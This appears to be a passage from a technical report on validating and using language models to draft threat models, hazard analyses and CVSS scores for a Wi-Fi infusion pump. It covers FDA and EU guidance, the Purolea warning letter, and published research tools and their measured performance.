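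Suppose the model omits the pump's flawed networking library in 5% of runs. The chance that it passes 20 independent runs in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* runs without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 runs and 1% for 300. These figures apply only to the case tested, so even a thousand clean runs on one SBOM would not show how the model handles an SBOM in another format.

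Suppliers also change their models. FDA describes a manufacturer that uses a supplier's online project-management software, which updates automatically. Under their service agreement, the supplier sends a summary of each change with its test results. The manufacturer then assesses the effect on its own use, tests what the change might have affected and keeps a record. This procedure is good, but it is harder to apply to a language model. A supplier may report that a new model version reasons better, but the manufacturer can't infer from this that the model still copies component versions correctly.

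A scripted test needs an expected result, which is hard to define for open-ended tasks because engineers can describe the same threat in many acceptable ways. The tester can specify facts instead of wording. For the altered drug library, a correct row must name the route of attack and the possible overdose, and must not mention a control that the pump lacks. This approach works less well for brainstorming, where the most useful suggestion may be one the test's writers hadn't thought of.

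### A test plan for the pump's risk file

FDA has no standard test plan for language models, but its examples for some high-risk functions combine a detailed script with repeated tests in various scenarios. A manufacturer can test a model that writes rows in the risk file the same way.

The manufacturer might start with 20 fixed reference cases from finished projects. Each contains the source documents and a list of facts that the output must or must not include. Engineers agree on the list before they see any output. Some cases should have conflicting or incomplete documents. One could contain two versions of the alarm test report. Another could contain a signature test that covers only drug libraries sent over Wi-Fi, so a row claiming protection for libraries loaded by cable would fail. In a third, the documents could omit encryption, and the model should report that the information is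 missing. The people who write the model's instructions should not see all the cases, or they may tune the instructions to the test.

Running each case 15 times gives 300 results, which show the average performance across the set. But 15 runs give little information about any one case, so the manufacturer could run the few most dangerous cases 60 times each. It should set its limits in advance. For example, it might tolerate clumsy wording but reject a model that invents a control or omits a serious threat even once. If the same model also assigns scores, the tester should count how often a finding moves between acceptable and unacceptable from one run to the next. When a test fails and the engineers rewrite the instructions, they should restart the count and keep the failed runs in the record.

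The results apply only to the configuration tested. The manufacturer should therefore use a pinned model, a specific version that the supplier has committed not to change. It should also fix the instructions, the settings and any software that searches for source documents, since changing any of them can change the output. If the supplier offers no pinned version, the manufacturer can rerun a few reference cases before each working session, which will catch large changes but may miss small ones.

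The manufacturer should run the full set of reference cases when it adopts a new model version or gives the model a new task, such as scoring. After a small change to the instructions, it can rerun only the cases the change might affect. It should also revalidate when it starts giving the model a new type of document or uses the model for a different kind of device. If an engineer finds a serious error during normal work, the manufacturer should add it as a reference case. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the manufacturer should ask for enough notice to test the replacement. Engineers still have to check the model's work, because a model that passes every case can still get a row wrong.

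### The Purolea warning letter

FDA has warned at least one company for relying on AI-written quality documents without checking them. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, which FDA had inspected the previous October. The company told inspectors that it used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA's rules. It had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each batch. FDA found that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, and cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires a drug company's quality unit to approve or reject such procedures and specifications.

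The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it had not known about this legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. FDA cited this as an example of overreliance on AI.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, FDA requires an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The agency also told Purolea it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, and asked how the company would verify the quality of drugs still on sale.

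The regulations that FDA cited apply to drugs, and the device rules do not give a quality unit the same role. But ISO 13485 requires device manufacturers to review and approve controlled documents before issuing them, so a device company that used AI-written procedures unread would also break the rules. Purolea's excuse would not help a device company either, because Congress requires an SBOM for the pump whether or not a model mentions one. Device manufacturers also have a duty to validate the AI. FDA faulted Purolea for failing to review what the AI wrote and did not ask about validation, but an inspector at a device company could ask about both.

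AI may have had little to do with Purolea's problems. FDA found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. It would probably also have failed the inspection if a careless consultant, rather than AI, had written its documents. FDA identifies no specific error in the AI-written documents, so the letter is poor evidence of how well AI drafts them.

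Outsourced Pharma (2026) gives AI a larger role, noting that FDA devoted a separate section of the letter to its misuse and treated it as a separate deficiency. But in that section FDA applied existing rules on quality units and process validation. In BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), Gourav Pandey of the drug company Takeda and Svyatoslav Borshchenko, who runs the vendor GxPilot, read the letter mainly as a message about quality systems. That reading suits a vendor, but it fits the text better. AI may have made the most difference to process validation, where the company apparently assumed it had nothing to do because the agent had not mentioned any requirement. But the only evidence for this is the company's own explanation, and a competent quality unit would have known the rule.

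Pandey and Borshchenko's advice would also suit a device manufacturer. They recommend gathering the approved source documents before drafting begins and keeping evidence of who checked the result and what they changed. They say a company does not need to keep every informal prompt.

FDA does not appear to have sent another warning letter about AI-written manufacturing documents since then. Earlier letters involving AI instead addressed whether the AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

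### Draft rules for medicines

For drug companies, FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes using AI to draft a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The exclusion would normally cover a model that corrects the grammar of a finished summary, but it might not cover one that chooses which safety results go into the summary. FDA says its recommendations may also be relevant to devices intended for use with drugs, which would include the pump, but it directs device manufacturers to its device guidance.

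The document is still a draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page from FDA's drug centre. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. A final version may use the term "super intelligence", which is replacing "artificial intelligence" on FDA's website under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

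The EU's draft Annex 22, which would add AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, is stricter about language models. As PharmTech (2026) explains, the draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or LLMs in "critical GMP applications", but they may use them for less critical work that qualified staff check. Whether drafting counts as critical would presumably depend on the document, since an internal training outline is very different from the instructions for making a batch.

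The final version may be less strict. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported in *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, that a consultation had suggested support for allowing generative AI, and that the agency was still considering the results. It asked experts how to validate models whose output varies, whether safeguards can reliably catch fabricated data, and how manufacturers can track changes by cloud suppliers. The pump's manufacturer faces all these problems, although Annex 22 would not apply to its devices.

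Companies have also asked European medicines regulators which uses of generative AI in submissions are acceptable and what to disclose, according to notes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026). Annex 22 is unlikely to settle those questions because it concerns manufacturing.

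## Drafting the threat model and hazard analysis

The threat model covers attacks on the pump, while the hazard analysis covers every way the pump could hurt someone, including worn parts, software faults and human error. Engineers build both by going through the system piece by piece and asking what could go wrong. A language model can draft all of this in minutes, but some of the facts it needs are available only from the manufacturer's documents or its engineers.

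### Describing the pump and drawing its data flows

Given the requirements and design documents, the model can write a good description of the pump and list its components and connections. If the prompt is only "a Wi-Fi infusion pump", the model will describe a typical one, because it has no information about details specific to this pump, such as the service port behind a rubber cover.

The engineers then draw a data flow diagram. The notation MITRE uses has five symbols. An external entity is anything outside the manufacturer's control, such as a nurse. A process is running code, a data store holds data, and a data flow is a route that data take. A trust boundary is a closed dashed line around the parts the engineers trust equally.

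The model can draft this diagram from the design documents, but it will probably leave out connections that the documents don't mention. People can easily do this too. In MITRE's example diagram of a fictional ankle monitor, the maintenance ports aren't connected to anything, and MITRE suggests adding the technicians who use them so that nobody overlooks those routes later. A diagram of the infusion pump could similarly omit the cable for loading drug libraries.

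Trust boundaries are harder for the model to draw because they represent the engineers' assumptions rather than physical parts. As a rule of thumb, MITRE suggests drawing one at each control, such as a login or a firewall. The model can apply that rule, but it can't detect that a hospital's contractors all share one administrator account on the drug-library server, which makes the login there much less trustworthy than it looks. MITRE also puts the ankle monitor's external interfaces and its core operating system in separate boundaries, so that the team asks what happens if the Bluetooth software crashes. The pump's engineers should separate the Wi-Fi software from the motor-control code for the same reason.

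### Applying STRIDE to each element

STRIDE is a list of six types of threat that Microsoft uses in its threat modelling tool. In the "STRIDE per element" method, engineers check each element of the diagram against the types that usually affect that kind of element.

| Threat type | Meaning | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another user or system, for example with a stolen password | External entities, processes |
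| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | External entities, processes, sometimes data stores |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not have it | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Stopping legitimate users from using the system | Processes, data stores, data flows |
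| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that the system should not grant | Processes |

A small diagram of the pump might have four external entities, three processes, three data stores and seven data flows. That gives 56 combinations to check, or 59 if the engineers also consider repudiation for data stores. A model doesn't skip combinations out of boredom, as people do.

The table also helps a team decide when to stop brainstorming. In MITRE's example, the first round found no repudiation or information disclosure threats for the ankle monitor, and the empty cells suggested that the team had more to do. MITRE says this step may be complete once a team has filled the expected cells and is struggling to think of anything new. That reasoning fails when a model fills in the table, because the model can put a plausible threat in all 56 cells on its first attempt, without anyone having struggled.

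MITRE considers recording a threat more important than choosing the right category for it, so benchmarks that test only categorization provide limited evidence about threat modeling. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how well models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned STRIDE categories to threats against 5G networks. The best accuracy was 72%. The test supplied the threats, so it did not measure whether the models would have identified them. The models are also now old, so the 72% figure is mainly of historical interest.

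### Stating assumptions and proposing controls

The model can list the assumptions in its own draft, which is especially useful if the prompt asks it to separate facts it found in a document from things it supplied itself. But someone at the company has to confirm each assumption. For example, "Only trained staff can reach the service menu" may be true in the design but false in hospitals that never changed the default passcode.

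MITRE advises teams looking for threats to imagine that existing controls are absent or have failed. They should also ask whether a control creates new problems. For example, a model might suggest locking the pump after five wrong passcodes. This is standard advice for a website, but on a pump it could stop a nurse from changing a dose in an emergency. The model can propose controls such as digital signatures and explain them well, but it needs the design documents to determine whether the pump's processor can check a signature quickly enough or has anywhere safe to store a key.

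### Hazards without an attacker

Safety engineers have several methods for finding hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part in turn and work out how it could fail and what would follow. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured brainstorming session in which a team applies words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each function of the system. If the word is "late" and the function is a pump's alarm, the team asks what could delay the alarm and who would be harmed.

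Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists software logic, mismatched timing and poor coordination between people and machines among the causes of such accidents. Engineers describe who or what controls each action, then look for four types of unsafe control action. For example, a pump might fail to sound its alarm when it should, sound it when it shouldn't, sound it too late, or stop it too soon. For each unsafe action, the engineers set a safety constraint, such as a maximum delay for the alarm.

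The hazard analysis and the threat model together produce ten findings about the pump. The last column shows what the AI model would need to have read to propose each finding with confidence.

| Finding | Type | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An attacker uses the flawed networking library to alter a drug library in transit | Tampering | SBOM and data flow diagram |
| 2. The update service installs an old, vulnerable software version | Tampering | Update design and penetration test report |
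| 3. A flood of network traffic stops an alarm from reaching the nurses' station | Denial of service | Route that alarms take through the network |
| 4. A malformed message restarts the alarm software repeatedly | Denial of service | List of unfixed defects |
| 5. An intruder logs in as a technician with the default passcode | Spoofing | Service manual |
| 6. Someone loads an altered drug library by cable | Tampering | Scope of the signature test |
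| 7. A pump that a hospital has sold still contains the Wi-Fi password | Information disclosure | Instructions for disposal |
| 8. Someone opens the casing and takes control through an internal port | Elevation of privilege | Circuit drawings |
| 9. Nurses share a login, so nobody can prove who changed a dose | Repudiation | Login and logging design |
| 10. A software change delays the alarm for a blocked line | Hazard without an attacker | Alarm requirements and test reports |

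A model given no documents could guess several of these findings, such as the default passcode, because they are common in connected devices, but it would have no evidence that this pump has them. It would be much less likely to guess finding 4, which depends on one particular defect.

### The main designs

Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed how researchers build such tools. They found more than 200 papers in searches, the latest in May 2026, and kept 90 from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 29 concern FMEA, 16 hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA, a method common in the car industry), 14 assurance cases, 11 general safety analysis, 10 STPA and 10 fault trees. Twenty-six of the 90 only discuss ideas without fully implementing them, and the other 64 fall into four groups by method.

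| Design | Papers | What it adds | Main weakness for the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38 | Instructions and a pasted description | The model fills gaps with facts about typical pumps |
| Retrieval | 15 | Passages from stored documents | The search may not return the passage that matters |
| Knowledge graph | 8 | Recorded links between parts, failures, harms and controls | Someone has to build the graph and keep it correct |
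| Fine-tuning | 3 | Further training on specialist text | Training does not keep up with changes to the device |

These numbers don't describe research on threat modelling, because Gangopadhyay and colleagues left out cybersecurity papers that had no safety analysis. They also cite only three papers that deal directly with medical-device safety, and two of those are about radiotherapy.

Retrieval is the most practical choice for the pump, because most of the missing facts are already in company documents. A knowledge graph could be better for tracing indirect effects. If it records that the alarm depends on the Wi-Fi module and that the module contains the flawed library, software can follow those links and give the model both facts together. A text search for "alarm" might not return the SBOM. However, if the graph lacks one of those links, the software would miss the connection too.

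Fine-tuning looks less promising. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) compared models adapted to security or telecommunications with general ones, testing eight models in 52 configurations on six 5G threats. The adapted models did not consistently do better. Some outputs contained invented categories, or explanations that contradicted the chosen category. The test covered only six threats and all the models were small, so a larger fine-tuned model might do better. But even a well-trained model would need to look up the pump's current software version.

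Several models can also work together. One might propose threats while another criticises them, or several might analyse the pump separately so that engineers can compare the results. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe this as increasingly common, though researchers have tested many of these systems only on a few examples. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a list is complete, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same things.

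### Three working systems

ThreMoLIA is a threat modelling tool from the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden, which now works on it with the telecoms company Ericsson. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes the tool's four components. The first collects design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models. The second converts text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and retrieves the documents whose vectors are closest to that of the engineer's request. The third combines those documents with fixed instructions and the data flow diagram to form a prompt. The fourth checks the format of the result, tests its content and gives the engineers a quality score.

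Jedrzejewski and colleagues expected some problems with retrieval. Too much text can bury an important detail, and the end of a long input may be cut off. Models also tend to select text that another model wrote over human-written text. In later versions of the pump's file, an old AI-drafted threat model might therefore be retrieved instead of the test report that contradicts it.

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools that draws on public records. The tools are for devices that contain machine learning, and the examples are mostly blood glucose systems, but much of the set would also suit the pump.

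An analyst edits a template of such a system's usual components to match the device and works out the data flows by hand. In a first questionnaire, the manufacturer states what a product must have to be compatible with the device, such as Bluetooth or a USB connection. The analyst then identifies every commercial product that qualifies. A second questionnaire covers the communication protocols, operating systems and third-party libraries of the device and each of those products, and how people use them.

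The tools use the answers as search terms in the CVE database, a public register of known software vulnerabilities. They also search FDA's device summaries, its recall records and its MAUDE database of reports about malfunctions, injuries and deaths. For the pump, a search could show problems that makers of similar products have already had. Mitra and colleagues found one recall in FDA's highest risk class, which affected more than 90,000 users and concerned a possible security flaw in remote controllers for insulin pumps.

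In the last stage, software fills in a prompt with the device description, the data flow, one component and one known vulnerability. The model returns the steps an attacker could take to get from that flaw to patient harm. The software repeats this for each vulnerability at each vulnerable point. It ignores existing controls, so the analyst must discard the attacks the design already prevents.

This approach gives the model real evidence, but only about problems that someone has reported. A new flaw in the pump's own code won't be in any of the databases. Public device summaries don't fill that gap. Mitra and colleagues found that the summaries for more than 65% of devices with machine learning described either no security assessment method or an inadequate one. The evaluation is also limited. One of the tools, which searches for research on attacks against machine learning, found relevant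 vulnerabilities for four of five devices. The researchers demonstrated the other tools on selected cases and did not compare the results with an expert's analysis.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that makes it harder for the model to skip parts of the analysis. The model first writes the possible losses, the hazards, and a list of controllers and their actions. Ordinary software then creates four empty slots for every control action, one for each type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with a specific unsafe action or explain why none applies. If the pump has 12 control actions, the model must complete 48 slots.

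Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague language, unverified standards and broken links between entries. If any check reports an error, the tool blocks the PDF and email versions of the report unless an engineer overrides the block with a written reason. The engineer can always read the draft itself.

The slots guarantee that the model addresses every action on the list, but the model also wrote the list and may have left actions out. If it omits the technician who loads drug libraries by cable, the tool creates no slots for the technician and the analysis still looks complete. The engineers should therefore check the list of controllers and actions especially carefully before the tool continues. The eight automatic checks mostly cover wording and structure, so a false statement could pass all of them if it is precise and well linked.

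### How many real threats the models find

The most encouraging result comes from Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They tested ThreMoLIA, using GPT-5, and Microsoft's conventional tool on two applications deliberately built with security flaws, a cloud system with 7 known vulnerabilities and a banking application with 63. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert then judged which flaws were covered by the threats each tool identified.

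ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities (93%), while Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). Part of this gap comes from ten flaws in the banking application's AI customer support, a feature the pump doesn't have. Microsoft's tool missed all ten. Without them, ThreMoLIA still did much better on the banking application, covering 48 of 53 vulnerabilities at best, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

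Extra documents improved coverage, but the largest set did not give the best result. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the banking application's 63 flaws with only a data flow diagram, 54 with some project documentation and 52 with more. Merging the last two results raised the total to 58, so each included flaws that were not in the other. A manufacturer could likewise run the model with different sets of documents and combine the lists.

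ThreMoLIA's developers ran this test themselves, and they took the best configuration as representative. Both applications are public, so GPT-5's training data may include them, although the developers changed the names to reduce this risk. They also did not count false positives. ThreMoLIA automatically removes threats it classifies as invented, and Adamov and colleagues treated the rest as valid even if they matched no known flaw. The test therefore shows that the tool finds many real problems, but it does not measure how much an engineer must read to find them.

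Comparisons with human experts have been less favourable, but they used older models. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, had six tools generate 56 threat models of two systems that identify people by their physical features, then compared the results with the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats resembled the human ones to some extent, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. The choice of prompt made about as much difference as the model's reasoning ability.

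These two results do not necessarily conflict. GPT-5 was probably better than many of the models in the earlier study, and finding well-known kinds of flaws is different from matching an expert's judgement about an unfamiliar design. A pump manufacturer needs both abilities, the first for the default passcode and the second for threats that depend on how nurses, pharmacists and servers interact.

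The early results for hazard analysis are also out of date. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several of them. In one study, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, engineers had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In a test of four models on HAZOP, between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little direct evidence of how much. None of these figures comes from a study of an infusion pump.

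### Generic threats, duplicates and missing hazards

A threat description can identify a real threat and still be useless. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues give examples from a face recognition system in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. ChatGPT generated a description in which attackers might try many different inputs, with a recommendation to limit the number of attempts. This is sensible but applies to almost any login. Another tool listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a control. In their slides, the researchers propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system.

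"An attacker could intercept network traffic" fails this test for the pump, while "An attacker on the hospital Wi-Fi could raise the maximum opioid dose, because the pump accepts an unsigned drug library" passes. People also write vague threats. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) criticises threat modelling in general for tending to produce them, and recommends recording what must be true before the attack, how it unfolds and what harm results. The manufacturer could require the model to fill in the same three fields. The engineers should send back or delete any entry whose attack conditions would fit any connected device.

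Duplicates are almost inevitable when a model applies STRIDE to every element. An altered drug library can appear as tampering with the server, the network connection and the pump's memory, and again as spoofing of the server. Software can help find these duplicates, but when Tetteh and colleagues matched entries by shared words, they missed many that meant the same thing in different words. Comparing the meaning of whole sentences raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. They call the higher rate an upper bound, so some of those matches may be wrong.

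Engineers should merge two entries only if they have the same cause, harm and control. For example, finding 3 should stay separate from an ordinary network outage, because an attacker can choose when the alarm fails.

Missed hazards are a more serious problem than duplicates. Gangopadhyay and colleagues report that studies of prompt-only tools repeatedly found that models missed rare hazards. This is unsurprising because models favour what is common in their training text. Suppose an update restarts the pump, which then loads its factory drug library until the hospital's server responds. For a few minutes the pump has the wrong dosing limits, even though no part has failed and nobody has attacked anything. A model might find this hazard if it receives the startup procedure and the update design together, but it probably won't if it analyses each component separately.

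The manufacturer can estimate how often the model misses known hazards, though not how many hazards everyone has missed. It can take ten hazards from its own complaint records, remove every reference to them from the documents it gives the model, and see how many the model finds. Private complaints are better for this than public recalls, which may be in the training data. If the model finds only three of the ten, the engineers know not to rely on it. If it finds eight, they still can't conclude that it finds 80% of all hazards, since the ones that led to complaints may be easier to imagine.

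### Who should draft first

If the model drafts first, the engineers get a long list straight away and can spend their time correcting it, but they may stop looking for anything that isn't on it. Siddique describes three effects on engineers who see an AI draft. The draft shapes their idea of what counts as a hazard. They spend 60% to 70% of their effort, by his estimate, checking what is already there. They also doubt their own ideas when the model hasn't suggested them. A fourth effect comes from managers, who see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for analysis.

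Siddique argues that these effects multiply. In an invented example, engineers working alone would find 70% of the pump's hazards, and the model would find 50%. Each of the first three effects cuts the engineers' chance of finding a hazard the model missed by a quarter. Together they reduce that chance from 70% to about 30%, because 0.7 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.30. The final list then contains 50% + (50% × 0.30), or about 65% of the hazards, which is less than the 70% the engineers would have found alone.

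If the engineers and the model work separately and then combine their lists, they find 1 − (0.3 × 0.5), or 85%, of the hazards. This assumes that their misses are independent. In practice both will tend to miss the rare hazards, so the gain will be smaller.

The same arithmetic suggests that a tool's capability also matters, contrary to Siddique's conclusion that its effect depends entirely on how people use it. If the model finds 80% of the hazards, letting it draft first gives about 86%, compared with 70% for the engineers alone. Having the engineers and the model work separately is still better, at 94%, but the difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 8. As models improve, the order of work will probably matter less for common hazards, though it could still matter a lot for the rare ones that models miss.

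The theory is plausible, but Siddique did not test it on safety engineers, and its support comes mainly from other fields. In one experiment he cites, involving 758 consultants, using AI for tasks beyond its abilities lowered performance by 19 percentage points. A more relevant but weaker source is *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a pilot study in which 41 people judged whether proposed security threats were real. Those with access to an older LLM wrongly accepted more threats, and everyone who received the model's advice took the first answer it gave. Only 2 of the 21 people who received the advice had hands-on security experience, which may explain much of the result, since experienced engineers might be more sceptical.

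Companies that sell these tools tend to emphasise speed. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants claim to reduce certification effort by 60% to 80%. A fair test of these marketing claims would have to include the time engineers spend checking sources, removing duplicates and looking for omissions. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a study of medical devices that would measure this review effort alongside coverage and unsupported claims, but they have not yet published results. Adamov and colleagues did not measure analysts' time.

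For the pump, the engineers should draft first wherever a mistake could change a dose, silence an alarm or affect many pumps at once. They can then have the model list threats from their diagram and documents, without showing it their own list, and compare the two. Afterwards they can show the model their list and ask what is missing. For low-harm parts, such as the battery-level screen, the model can reasonably draft first. The engineers should keep the dated list they wrote before seeing the model's suggestions, because it shows which hazards they found, which the model found, and whether the model is adding anything.

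## Scoring and ranking the findings

A manufacturer can't fix ten findings at once, so it ranks them. The ranking affects which parts of the pump the engineers redesign, what the penetration testers try first and which risks the company accepts. A flaw ranked near the bottom may stay in the pump as residual risk, so scoring a dangerous flaw two points too low can leave it unfixed.

### Exploitability and patient harm

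Safety engineers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and estimate the probability and severity of each harm. Past attacks are a poor guide to the probability of future ones. The update service could go five years without an attack, and then someone could publish working instructions for one. This is why FDA bases security risk on exploitability, which depends on things an engineer can examine today, such as whether an attacker needs a password.

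An easy attack may do little harm, so the manufacturer also has to pass security findings to the safety assessment. For finding 1, the altered drug library, the safety team would record the overdose in its ISO 14971 risk file, with a severity assigned by a clinician, and decide what controls are needed. The manufacturer could decide in advance to assume that any easily exploitable vulnerability will be exploited, rather than make up a probability. FDA also wants manufacturers to check that security controls don't create safety risks, and vice versa.

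If someone asks a model for "the risk" of a finding, it can easily merge the difficulty of the attack and the severity of the injury into one grade. A reviewer then can't tell whether "medium" means that the attack is difficult or that the injury would be minor.

### Working out a CVSS score

CVSS, maintained by the US non-profit FIRST, gives manufacturers a common way to grade vulnerabilities. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* describes the base score as covering the qualities of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users' environments. Two optional sets of metrics adjust the score, one for changing circumstances, such as a newly published attack, and the other for a particular user's network.

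An analyst grades eight metrics to calculate the base score. In finding 2, anyone on the pump's local network can send an update command without logging in. The pump then installs an old software version, which changes its settings and makes the pump unusable during the installation.

| Metric | Grade for finding 2 | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Adjacent | 0.62 | The attacker must be on the local network |
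| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 | The attack needs no special conditions |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 | The command needs no login |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | – | The attack affects only the pump |
| Confidentiality (C) | None | 0 | The attacker learns nothing private |
| Integrity (I) | High | 0.56 | Altered settings could change a dose |
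| Availability (A) | High | 0.56 | Staff can't use the pump during the installation |

Analysts write these grades as a vector: AV:A/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:H. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, list the number for each grade, and Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out the formula. When the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)] = 6.42 × [1 − 1 × 0.44 × 0.44] = 5.18

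Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84

Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place = 8.1

The unrounded total is 8.01, which ordinary rounding would turn into 8.0. A total above 10 counts as 10, and a vulnerability with no impact scores 0. With unchanged scope, impact can contribute at most 5.9 points and exploitability at most 3.9. Since FDA bases security risk on exploitability, the manufacturer should report the impact and exploitability scores along with the total.

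One different grade can change the result a good deal:

| Change to finding 2 | New score |
|---|---|
| Scope changed | 9.3 |
| Attack vector: network | 9.1 |
| Privileges required: low | 7.3 |
| User interaction: required | 7.3 |
| Attack complexity: high | 6.8 |
| Availability: none | 6.5 |

A newer version, CVSS 4.0, was released in 2023 and has 11 base metrics. According to Sophos, analysts using it grade the effects on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately, and distinguish passive from active user interaction. Version 3.1 is the better choice for this example because readers can check the calculation by hand. Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?* explains that version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table, and that most published scores still use version 3. Most of the research on language models and the main guide for medical devices also use version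 3.

### Ten findings and a limit of 7.0

The pump's ten findings now have scores. Only the score for finding 2 comes from a full calculation, and the others are illustrative. Suppose the company requires engineers to design out any finding that scores 7.0 or more, which means changing the pump so that the attack no longer works.

| Finding | Score | Under the company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered drug library in transit | 9.1 | Design out |
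| 2. Update command without a login installs old software | 8.1 | Design out |
| 3. Network flood stops an alarm reaching the nurses' station | 8.0 | Design out |
| 4. Malformed message restarts the alarm software | 7.7 | Design out |
| 5. Default technician passcode | 7.5 | Design out |
| 6. Altered drug library loaded by cable | 7.2 | Design out |
| 7. Wi-Fi password left in a sold pump | 7.1 | Design out |
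| 8. Internal port behind the casing | 6.5 | Decide individually |
| 9. Shared nurse login | 5.3 | Decide individually |
| 10. Software change delays the blocked-line alarm | 4.3 | Decide individually |

The limit of 7.0 is also the lowest score in the CVSS "high" range. The company's rule requires action above the limit but doesn't make lower scores acceptable. This matters in Europe, where notified bodies object to accepting risks based on a score alone.

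CVSS fits the last two findings poorly. It has no metric for repudiation, so the 5.3 for the shared login depends on a guess about how the missing record might affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Finding 10 has no attacker, so its 4.3 is only a placeholder. The safety assessment has to set its priority, because a late alarm could kill a patient.

CVSS also measures severity rather than risk. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that FIRST warns against using it to measure risk, and that critics fault it for ignoring consequences for human life. The base score also doesn't rise as attacks become easier, although FDA expects exploitability to increase over the life of a device. The manufacturer can use the score as one input, but it needs other reasons for leaving finding 8 unfixed in the pump for ten years.

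### MITRE's rubric for medical devices

CVSS was designed for company computer systems. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), written for MITRE under a contract with FDA, adapts it to hospitals. The rubric has a tree of questions for each metric. The analyst records every answer, including those that don't affect the score. If the analyst doesn't know an answer, they use the grade that gives the highest score.

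For impact, the analyst grades six kinds of data or function, including patient identity, monitoring, delivery of therapy and passwords, and uses the worst grade. The rubric flags answers that suggest possible harm to a patient, so that the analyst considers a separate safety analysis. In one infusion pump example, an attacker can alter a drug library but a clinician has to approve the change on the pump, so user interaction is "required". Coley and Chase acknowledge that the rubric has no separate question for alarms or dosing limits, so analysts scoring a pump need to consider them under therapy and monitoring.

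The score for finding 2 depends on which protocol the update command uses. The rubric grades the attack vector as "network" if the attack uses the Internet Protocol (IP) or related protocols, even inside a hospital. The score of 8.1 is right under the rubric only if the command uses a more basic local protocol. If it travels over IP, the score becomes 9.1, the same as finding 1. A model can't settle this from the phrase "local network" in a test report, so someone has to look up the protocol.

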